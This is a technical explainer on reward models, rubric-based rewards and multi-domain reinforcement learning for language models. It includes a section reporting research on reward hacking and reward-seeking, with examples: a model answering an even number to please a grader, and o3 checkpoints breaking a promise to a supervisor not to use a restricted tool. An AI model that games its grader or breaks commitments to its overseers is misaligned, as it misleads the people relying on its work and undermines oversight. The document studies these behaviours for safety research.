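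Not all generative scorers seem to have this weakness. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 95.6% on a sample of RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with DeepSeek-GRM's 83.8% on the full set. It did worse than DeepSeek-GRM on safety. On *RewardBench 2*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 89.8% in mathematics, while the scalar model with the highest overall score got 77.6%.

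Liu and colleagues examined ten errors from each benchmark. The principles were usually sensible, but the critiques contained mistakes in counting, pattern matching or expert knowledge, and the weights were sometimes wrong. The researchers also disagreed with some of the benchmarks' labels. In one case they list as a failure, a user had complained that a chatbot's live cryptocurrency prices were wrong. DeepSeek-GRM gave a higher score to a reply in which the chatbot admitted it had no access to live prices, but the benchmark's label favoured a reply with a new list of prices, which DeepSeek-GRM had no way to check.

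Writing critiques also takes far more computation than producing a number. Sampling them in parallel limits the delay but not the computation. DeepSeek still used this kind of scorer to train its later V4 model, described below.

### What more data improves

Sampling uses more computation for each score. In their WorldPM experiments, Wang and colleagues instead tested how more training data affects a scalar reward model. They paired answers to the same StackExchange question and treated the one with more net votes as better. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs.

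Preferences from one subject carried over surprisingly well to others. In an early trial, a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board predicted people's votes on chatbot replies with 62.9% accuracy, almost the same as the 62.8% for a model trained on the whole site.

The effect of more data depended on the kind of preference:

| What the test measures | Effect of more training data |
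|---|---|
| Spotting replies that are off-topic, incomplete or contain planted errors | Improvement at every model size |
| Picking correct answers in mathematics, code, science and similar subjects | Steady improvement at 72 billion parameters, mixed results at 7 billion, none at 1.5 billion |
| Predicting subjective preferences of users, expert raters or GPT-4 | No steady improvement at any size |

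Wang and colleagues partly blame style for the subjective results. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some tests favoured long, heavily formatted replies. After they adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the adjustment made little difference to the expert ratings.

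Disagreement between people would also limit how far the loss can fall. If 70% of people prefer one reply and 30% prefer the other, no reward model can get its average loss on that pair below 0.61, however much data it is trained on. This could explain why the loss stops falling, but not why it rose on some tests.

StackExchange votes were still useful as a starting point. The team fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 expert comparisons, with and without the StackExchange training. Including that training raised accuracy on mathematics from 69.9% to 77.2%, but accuracy on people's votes only from 64.8% to 66.7%. Wang and colleagues call what the models learn a "world preference", but these results suggest that it is mostly about correctness, which people tend to agree on.

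### Combining specialist scorers

The mathematics data helped DeepSeek-GRM on safety, but domains can also interfere with each other. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter generative reward models on comparisons in mathematics, code and safety. One of their starting models scored 71.9% on RewardBench's safety questions. Training on mathematics lowered this to 68.9%, and adding code lowered it to 68.0%. Adding safety data raised it to 82.2%, but accuracy in mathematics then fell from 94.0% to 92.6%. These models were much smaller than DeepSeek-GRM, and studies by Bai and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues had found less interference in larger models.

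RM-OPD first trains a separate teacher for each domain, using reinforcement learning. It then combines them through on-policy distillation, in which one student learns to match the teachers on judgements that the student itself writes. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a judgement, the learning signal is

$$\log \frac{\text{probability the teacher gives the token}}{\text{probability the student gives the token}}.$$

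If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is about +1.1, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the signal is −2.3. These signals indicate which parts of a critique to change, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's training gives one reward to the whole judgement.

Mathematics judgements are long, so they made up 63% of the student's text, while safety judgements made up 15%. RM-OPD therefore gives each domain a fixed share of the training signal. Without this correction, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety.

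The table compares the separate teachers with two ways of training a single model on all three domains. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are two more benchmarks for reward models.

| Benchmark | Separate teachers | Mixed training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 81.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| RewardBench | 91.7% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| JudgeBench | 75.4% | 69.0% | 73.1% |

RM-OPD recovered most of what mixed training lost, though it also required training three teachers. Results outside the three domains were less consistent. RM-OPD scored higher than mixed training on ordinary chat (61.0% to 58.1%) but lower on one test of creative writing (65.0% to 67.7%).

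Su and colleagues' model only picks the better of two responses, but policy training usually needs a number for each response. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to train a generative reward model, gets these numbers from a tournament. The reward model compares responses in pairs, and a response drops out after two losses. First place gets a reward of 1, last place gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced in between. The rewards depend only on rank, so the best of eight responses gets 1 even if all eight are terrible.

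### Different preferences for the same task

Doing well in mathematics, code and safety doesn't show that a reward model can serve people with different tastes. *RMGAP*, the benchmark behind the earlier example about armed robbery, tests part of this ability. It has 1,097 instances in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, each built in four steps:

1. The researchers take a prompt from a public dataset.
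2. Language models write four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
3. A language model reads all four and writes a new prompt for each one, designed so that only this response fits.
4. Language models paraphrase each new prompt twice, which gives 12 prompts per instance.

Each response is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three. A reward model that always ranked the four responses in the same order would therefore score exactly 25% when picking the best of four and 50% when comparing pairs, the same as random guessing would on average. A reward model can do better only by using the prompt.

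Qwen3-235B, a general language model that the researchers asked to rank all four responses, was the most accurate of the 24 reward models tested. It picked the right response 49.27% of the time, but gave the same ranking for all three versions of a prompt only 16% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate at 49.16% and gave the same ranking 58% of the time. Its accuracy was highest on chat, at 56%, and lowest on reasoning, at 42%.

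General language models did badly when they scored each response separately. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the right response only 29% of the time, and a small Qwen model did so 20% of the time, which is worse than chance. Ties may explain some of this, because whole-number scores often tie and *RMGAP* counts a tie for first place as a failure. Adding up several judgements, as DeepSeek-GRM does, would break many of these ties. The generative scorers in *RMGAP* were all general chat models from 2025 or earlier, so newer or specially trained ones may do better.

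The benchmark also provides little evidence about how reward models handle real disagreement, because each prompt states what its writer wants. The five dimensions cover style rather than values, all the prompts are in English, and language models wrote both the responses and the final prompts. A reward model that scores low has trouble following stated preferences, but a high score wouldn't show that it could serve people who disagree about religion or politics.

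### From benchmark scores to trained policies

*RMGAP* didn't train policies with the reward models it tested, so we don't know whether a reward model with a higher score would lead to a better chatbot. *RewardBench 2* examined this question for its own scores, with two ways of using a reward model.

The first was to pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses on seven other tests. The second was to train a policy with each of 17 reward models. The benchmark was much less useful here. Low scores identified poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

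Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when they came from a different starting model than the policy, or when they had been trained on different kinds of prompts. *RewardBench 2* concludes that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. It recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model, rather than using that reward model directly.

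Choosing among 16 responses is an easier test for a reward model than training a policy, because the starting model wrote all 16, whereas a policy in training moves away from that model. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models were about equally good at picking the best response, but policies trained on two of them soon got worse as they exploited errors in the rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a policy's replies grew longer and longer when it was trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

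Benchmarks for personal preferences have the same difficulty. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with a ranking of the policies they produced. The correlation was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. Two other tests of personalisation did worse, at 0.14 and 0.03.

Training policies on a reward model's scores gives better evidence of how the model handles new tasks. *PaTaRM* (2025) left instruction-following tasks out of its generative reward model's training, then gave the model rubrics for them. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on its scores improved by 22.7% on one test of following instructions, and did better than a policy trained with a Skywork scalar model. This is good evidence that a scorer can apply written criteria to a kind of task it wasn't trained on, although it didn't have to write those criteria unaided.

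Benchmarks for generative reward models may be more useful if they check the reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy alone was only weakly related to the quality of the trained policies. A score that also required a sound rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark. DeepSeek-GRM's training rewarded only the verdict, so it did not directly discourage the unsound rationales that this score penalises.

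## Rubric rewards, and models that learn to please the scorer

DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria each time it judges, and nobody reads them before they affect training. A rubric instead fixes weighted criteria for each prompt in advance, so people can inspect and change them before training starts. A judge model then scores the response on each criterion separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing, where written criteria help different markers give the same work similar grades.

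### From criteria to a reward

In the simplest rubrics, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Write *w* for a criterion's weight, and *v* for its mark, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, combines the marks like this:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

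The rubric gives positive weights to things a response should do and negative weights to things it should avoid. A response that does everything it should and nothing it should avoid scores 1.

Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure has had a headache for three days and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Reply *A* explains the risk and suggests paracetamol. Reply *B* explains the risk, lists symptoms that need urgent care, tells the person to see a pharmacist before taking anything, and warns about alcohol and driving. The rubric here is invented.

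| Criterion | *A* | *B* | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests paracetamol and gives the usual dose | Yes | No | 4 | 2 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Recommends asking a pharmacist first | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Includes warnings unrelated to the question | No | Yes | −2 | −2 |

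With the first weights, *A* earns 5 + 4 = 9 of the 12 available points, so its reward is 0.75. *B* earns 5 + 2 + 1 and loses 2, so its reward is 0.50. In the second set of weights, two points shift from the practical suggestion to the two cautious criteria, so *A* scores 0.58 and *B* scores 0.67.

The judge gives the same marks under both sets of weights. Someone who wants an answer they can use tonight would probably choose the first set, and someone who worries about missed emergencies would choose the second. Whoever sets the weights chooses between these priorities for every prompt, which means thousands of times in a large training set.

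When a reward is shared across tasks, the rubrics for a poem and a diagnosis don't need a common scale if developers train on them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as they often do. GRPO compares each response with the average for its prompt, as DeepSeek-GRM's training did with judgements, and in its standard form also divides by the spread of the rewards for that prompt. The drawback is that a gap of 0.02 between the best and worst replies to one prompt can have as much influence as a gap of 0.5 on another.

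Developers can also combine rubrics with other rewards. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the judge answer "yes", "part" or "no" to each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A language model also gives the whole response a mark out of ten, because a story can meet every criterion and still be dull. Short programs check requirements such as a word limit. The reward is a weighted average of the three scores, and the mark out of ten counts for less as training goes on.

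### Gains in medicine and writing

In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a model with rubrics for medical questions. It scored up to 28% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating.

Fixed rubrics can stop helping fairly early in training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write stories. With a fixed rubric, its reward rose steadily to near the maximum, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

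Their alternative adds one criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward depends on the share of comparisons it wins. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. In 70.5% of cases, people preferred its stories to the original model's. On one automated fiction test, it beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while the model trained with a fixed rubric beat it in 57.5%. On another test, the two methods were almost level, at 80.9 and 80.3. The same approach raised the model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, and by 25.4% on the part that uses criteria doctors had agreed on.

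Weng and colleagues trained four models on 13,000 prompts that asked for writing, help with decisions or careful instruction-following. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 59.4 to 79.8 on a test of creative writing and from 70.0 to 76.4 on a broader writing test. A 30-billion-parameter version, which started with higher scores, gained only about 5 points on each. Language models grade both tests, so the human preferences in Motwani and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that readers would notice the difference.

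### Who writes the criteria

Doctors wrote HealthBench's rubrics. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 wrote the rubrics using only the prompts. According to Chen and colleagues, a rubric's criteria may come from the task's requirements, a model's past behaviour, or outside knowledge such as professional standards. None of these involves asking the people the results will affect.

Two AI companies have asked the public about the broader principles behind such criteria. Anthropic published a constitution, a list of principles for its Claude models, in May 2023. The principles came from the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and Anthropic's own research, according to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*.

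Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to draft an alternative. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Polis identified two groups from how people voted. The team kept statements that scored well when the two groups' rates of agreement were multiplied together. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.18, compared with 0.36 if 60% of each group agree. This screened out statements that split the groups, such as those on whether individual liberty or collective welfare should come first.

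About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless.

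OpenAI began its 2025 collective alignment project by having more than 1,000 people from several countries rank possible replies to prompts on which views might differ, and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a long document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI turned their objections into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

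Both projects reached people whom labelling contractors may not represent. One objection is that they only move the problem of combining preferences into the design of the process, since someone still has to choose the participants, the voting rule and the cut-off. For example, multiplying the groups' rates of agreement gives each group something close to a veto, which is defensible but very different from counting every vote equally.

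The conflict can also return when a model applies the principles. Nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be useful and careful, yet answering the headache question requires choosing between the two. Anthropic's training method samples principles from the constitution while generating data, so a principle that appears in five versions would get about five times the influence of one that appears once. The team merged similar statements, but deciding which statements are similar also affects how much influence each principle gets, as it did with near-duplicate responses.

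The better case for written principles is that people can see and dispute them, unlike the weights hidden in a pooled reward model.

### What policies learn from a rubric

A policy trained on a rubric may get better at the task, or it may get better at writing things the judge wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, using rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

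Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three reference judges rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference judges before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with reference judges before training, science | 76% | 92% |
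| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the reference judges marked as unmet. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of the run.

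The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes the judge gave full credit to a reply that met only part of a criterion, such as one that mentioned either the risk of ibuprofen or a safer painkiller when the criterion required both. It also credited claims that the reply only implied, and accepted text that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

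Developers can look for the point where training stops helping even if they don't pay for three frontier judges. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to produce the same text with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In each run, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reference judges' scores. The weak judge's own rewards couldn't be used to find this point, because they kept rising until about the end of training.

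### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward bad responses if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three reference judges preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

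Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics' weighting. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A long response full of relevant-sounding claims can therefore earn most of the points even if some of them are wrong.

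It is easier to list what a good medical answer should contain than every way it could mislead someone. Doctors seem to find this as hard as language models do, since about 76% of the weight in HealthBench is also given for including things. The medical gains described earlier may therefore partly reflect longer, more complete answers that aren't better overall.

The judges without rubrics were also language models, and they may undervalue thorough medical advice. The team ran each setting only once and didn't test whether adding more negative criteria would fix the problem.

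### How training can tolerate a bad judge

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using a range of judges. Three frontier models then scored the results.

The judge that agreed most with the frontier models didn't always produce the best policy. In one medical comparison, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, produced a policy that scored 0.45. Across all the tasks, policies trained with Gemma averaged only 0.01 below the best available and kept 95% of the possible improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about 45 cents with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

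Even so, the results don't fully support the title. Picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy kept 82% of the possible improvement on average, but only 46% on one set of medical tasks. Training with a very weak judge made the smallest Qwen3 model worse.

The two papers may be compatible, because cheap judges aren't necessarily weak. Gemma 4 26B is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, and both papers found that sufficiently poor judges do harm.

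The kind of error probably matters as well. Suppose a judge gives the wrong mark 30% of the time, at random. A response that meets a criterion still gets credit 70% of the time, and one that doesn't gets it 30% of the time, so over many examples training pushes in the right direction. An error that affects every response to a prompt equally does even less harm, because GRPO compares those responses only with one another. But if the judge always accepts a passing mention in place of an explanation, the policy earns nothing extra for explaining, and more training makes passing mentions more common. GPT-4o-mini erred mostly towards leniency on science questions, wrongly giving credit in 19.8% of cases and wrongly withholding it in 4.4%. Neither team compared random and systematic errors directly, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

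The papers also measured success differently. Plesner and colleagues scored every policy with rubrics, so their results can't show the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when their judges scored without the rubrics. A cheap judge may be good enough to train a policy to meet a rubric, even when the rubric rewards the wrong thing.

### Pleasing the grader

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes even if it has no representation of the judge, because training makes whatever was rewarded more common. But it might also learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. A grader here is anything that scores the model's output, such as a reward model, a rubric judge or a set of program tests.

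In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants isn't a reliable test either, since it may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what the model believed:

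1. They wrote articles, textbooks and papers that described a grader rewarding one behaviour and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferring the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

The grader gap is the rate of the behaviour in the copy that believes the grader wants it, minus the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants the opposite. If the documents merely made the behaviour more familiar, both copies would show it more often and the gap would stay near zero.

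The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They first used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The gap changed little when the documents contrasted two other authorities.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of promise-breaking:

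| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so by default it behaved much as if it expected a reward for finishing the task. Its honesty in the other condition isn't very reassuring, because it seems to depend on what the model believes about the grader, and that belief could change.

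Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose motives they had some reason to know. They trained three models to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right authority each time. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Yudelson and Ivanov found something similar in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, where they trained two open models on a variety of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models then cheated in unfamiliar kinds of task and sought reward more than before.

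The o3 result is strong evidence about one training run but weaker evidence about models in general. The versions tested had no safety training, so they weren't the model OpenAI released, and the upward trend was clearer on some tests than others. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The effect didn't appear, but Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to say why.

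### Why varied training might make this worse

When a model learns a shortcut that works only on its training tasks, the standard remedy is to train it on more varied tasks, where the shortcut fails. This remedy may not work for reward-seeking. Poems, proofs and medical answers have little in common, but a grader scores each of them in training, so a policy that works out what each grader rewards can score well on all of them.

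Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, if the total amount of training stays fixed, more varied training environments favour strategies that work across many of them, including seeking reward for its own sake.

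An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each successful use of a strategy raises its odds by 5%, and a model gets 100 training updates, split evenly across its environments. A reward-seeking strategy that works in every environment is reinforced up to 100 times, so its odds can grow about 131-fold. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. With two environments, it gets 50 updates and its odds grow about 11-fold. With 20 environments, it gets five and its odds grow by 28%. If reward-seeking starts out 100 times less likely than the local habit, it is still about nine times less likely after training on two environments, but slightly more likely after training on 20.

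*Physics of RL* uses a separate toy model and reaches the same conclusion, that enough variety in environments can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even when it is very unlikely at the start. Both arguments depend on reward-seeking transferring well between environments. If a model has to learn each grader's habits separately, reward-seeking loses much of its advantage. Helping the user also works in many environments, so variety should favour it too, as long as the graders reward it.

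This matters if we hope that one reward across many tasks will teach a model one set of values. If the policy has learned to follow the grader, negotiated rubric weights determine its behaviour only while it believes they apply. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking throughout training, since a model that wants to please its grader may also pass the final safety tests. Their method could still miss related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour, and that there is no particular reason to think it is the most likely.

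## Separate rewards for each domain, one final model

A chatbot developer may have an answer checker for mathematics, a set of tests for code and a rubric judge for conversation. The developer can use them all in a single training run, sending each response to the scorer for its domain, or train a separate policy, called a specialist, for each domain and then combine the specialists into one model.

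*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 came from training on mixed domains, while Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came from specialist models for separate domains. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 combines elements of both approaches, according to *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026). NVIDIA trains one policy on the domains in sequence, then uses the best checkpoint for each domain as a teacher to restore skills that a later stage has damaged.

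### How reward scales affect an update

Most of the training runs below use GRPO, as training on rubrics often does. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often 16, and GRPO turns each response's reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where *r*ᵢ is the response's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A limit on each update stops it from changing any token's probability too much. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect, but GRPO just uses the group's average.

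Subtracting the average removes differences in level between domains. If proofs usually score 0.9 and poems 0.3, a poem's advantage still depends only on how its score compares with those of other poems for the same prompt. Dividing by σ also removes differences in spread, but some versions of GRPO skip this step because it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. When 15 of 16 responses succeed, the one failure has an advantage of −3.75, compared with −0.97 for each failure when half succeed.

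The invented example below has two mathematics prompts and two summarising prompts. The last three columns give the average absolute value of the advantages.

| Prompt | Rewards | No scaling | Scaled by prompt | Scaled by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Summary 1 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
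| Summary 2 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 1.15 |

Without scaling, mathematics has about five times as much influence as summarising. Dividing by each prompt's own spread gives the two tasks equal influence, but it gives the first summarising prompt, where the responses hardly differ, almost as much influence as the second. The last column shows the result of dividing instead by a typical spread for the whole task (the root mean square of its prompts' standard deviations). This keeps the two tasks' influence fairly close while giving the first summarising prompt little influence.

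*GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on nine kinds of task involving long documents. Each had its own reward function, such as an exact match, the quality of a ranking or the overlap with a reference summary. The average size of the advantages varied less across tasks when they were scaled. Its standard deviation divided by its mean was 0.54 with no scaling, 0.34 with scaling by prompt and 0.18 with scaling by task.

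They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with scaling by task and an extra adjustment for each prompt's difficulty. It averaged 63.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for ordinary GRPO. It gained 4.5 points on a test of combining information from many documents but lost 2 points on a test of retrieval. Two other settings of the difficulty adjustment averaged 61.3 and 61.5, both below ordinary GRPO. These results are only weak evidence that evening out the advantages helps.

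Equal advantages don't give tasks equal influence either, because some tasks have more prompts. In Lv and colleagues' data, exact-match questions made up 34% of prompts and summaries 0.5%, so exact-match questions would have about 66 times as much influence even if advantages were scaled perfectly. The shares largely reflected how much good source material was available for each task, which is practical but doesn't account for how much users care about summaries.

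### Mixed training against merged specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* compared the two approaches directly, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 14 million example responses. They then used reinforcement learning in five domains, all with verifiable rewards:

- In mathematics, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one.
- In science, it was 1 for the right option in a multiple-choice question.
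- In coding, it came from running tests on the program.
- In instruction following, it was 1 only if the response met every instruction, such as a word limit.
- In tool use, a rule checked the state of a simulated workplace after the model had finished.

Five specialists each trained for 400 steps, and on-policy distillation then merged them. The mixed run trained on all five datasets together for 1,000 steps.

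| Test | Before reinforcement learning | That domain's specialist | Merged | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average of all nine tests | 48.0 | – | 61.6 | 61.2 |

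The mixed run took 10,051 GPU hours. The specialists took 15,779 hours and the distillation another 1,452, so mixed training reached a similar score with 58.3% of the computation. Part of the difference comes from the choice of schedule, since the specialists trained for twice as many steps in total. When the researchers merged specialists that had trained for 200 steps each, the average score was 57.0, about four points below the mixed run.

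Because the specialists all started from the same model, a developer can also merge them without distillation by combining their parameter changes directly. A plain average of the five scored only 53.7. A method called TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a parameter should rise or fall, scored 61.0 without any further training.

Training on one domain sometimes improved performance in another. Training on instruction following alone raised the score on AIME 2024, another mathematics test, from 56.0 to 67.8. Training on any one of the other four domains barely changed tool-use performance, but the mixed model was better at tool use than the tool-use specialist. The other domains seem to help with tool use only once the model has had some training in it.

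However, the mixed model was much worse at checking its own reasoning. The researchers showed each model its reasoning on a problem, without the final answer, and asked whether the reasoning was good enough. The mixed model scored 58.1 on average, compared with 81.0 for the merged model and 83.3 for the model before reinforcement learning. On one test of instruction following, it scored 27.5, although about 94% of its responses were right. If these scores measure plain accuracy, approving everything would have scored about 94, so the mixed model must have rejected the reasoning behind many correct responses. Some of these rejections may be a formatting problem, because a missing verdict counted as a rejection.

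### Evidence of interference

Other experiments have found that mixing domains reduces performance more. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 8,000 prompts each in mathematics, open conversation and instruction following. The second row of the table covers three separate models, each tested on its own domain.

| Training | Mathematics | Conversation | Instruction following |
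|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| One domain only | 61.7 | 45.1 | 38.6 |
| All three mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |
| One domain after another | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| CARE-RL | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

The mixed model achieved between 72% and 80% of the specialists' gains. Training on one domain after another weakened skills learned in earlier stages. The instruction-following score fell from 38.6 after the first stage to 36.9 after training on conversation and 36.7 after training on mathematics.

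CARE-RL also trains on the domains in sequence, but it records the main directions in which each stage moved the model's parameters. In later stages, it multiplies the part of an update that goes against one of these directions by 0.2, and the part that goes along one by 1.2. Suppose an earlier stage raised a parameter, and a new update would lower it by 0.5 while raising an unrelated one by 0.8. CARE-RL lowers the first by only 0.1 and still raises the second by 0.8. About half of CARE-RL's overall gain came from this step, and the rest came from a better scorer for conversation.

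Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, found a more serious loss in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After mixed GRPO training on mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation, the model improved in mathematics and conversation, but its coding score fell from 0.331 to 0.260. They didn't compare this with training the same model on code alone, so the other domains may not have caused the drop. They did make that comparison with a 4-billion-parameter model, and training on each domain separately beat mixed training in all four, though only slightly in code.

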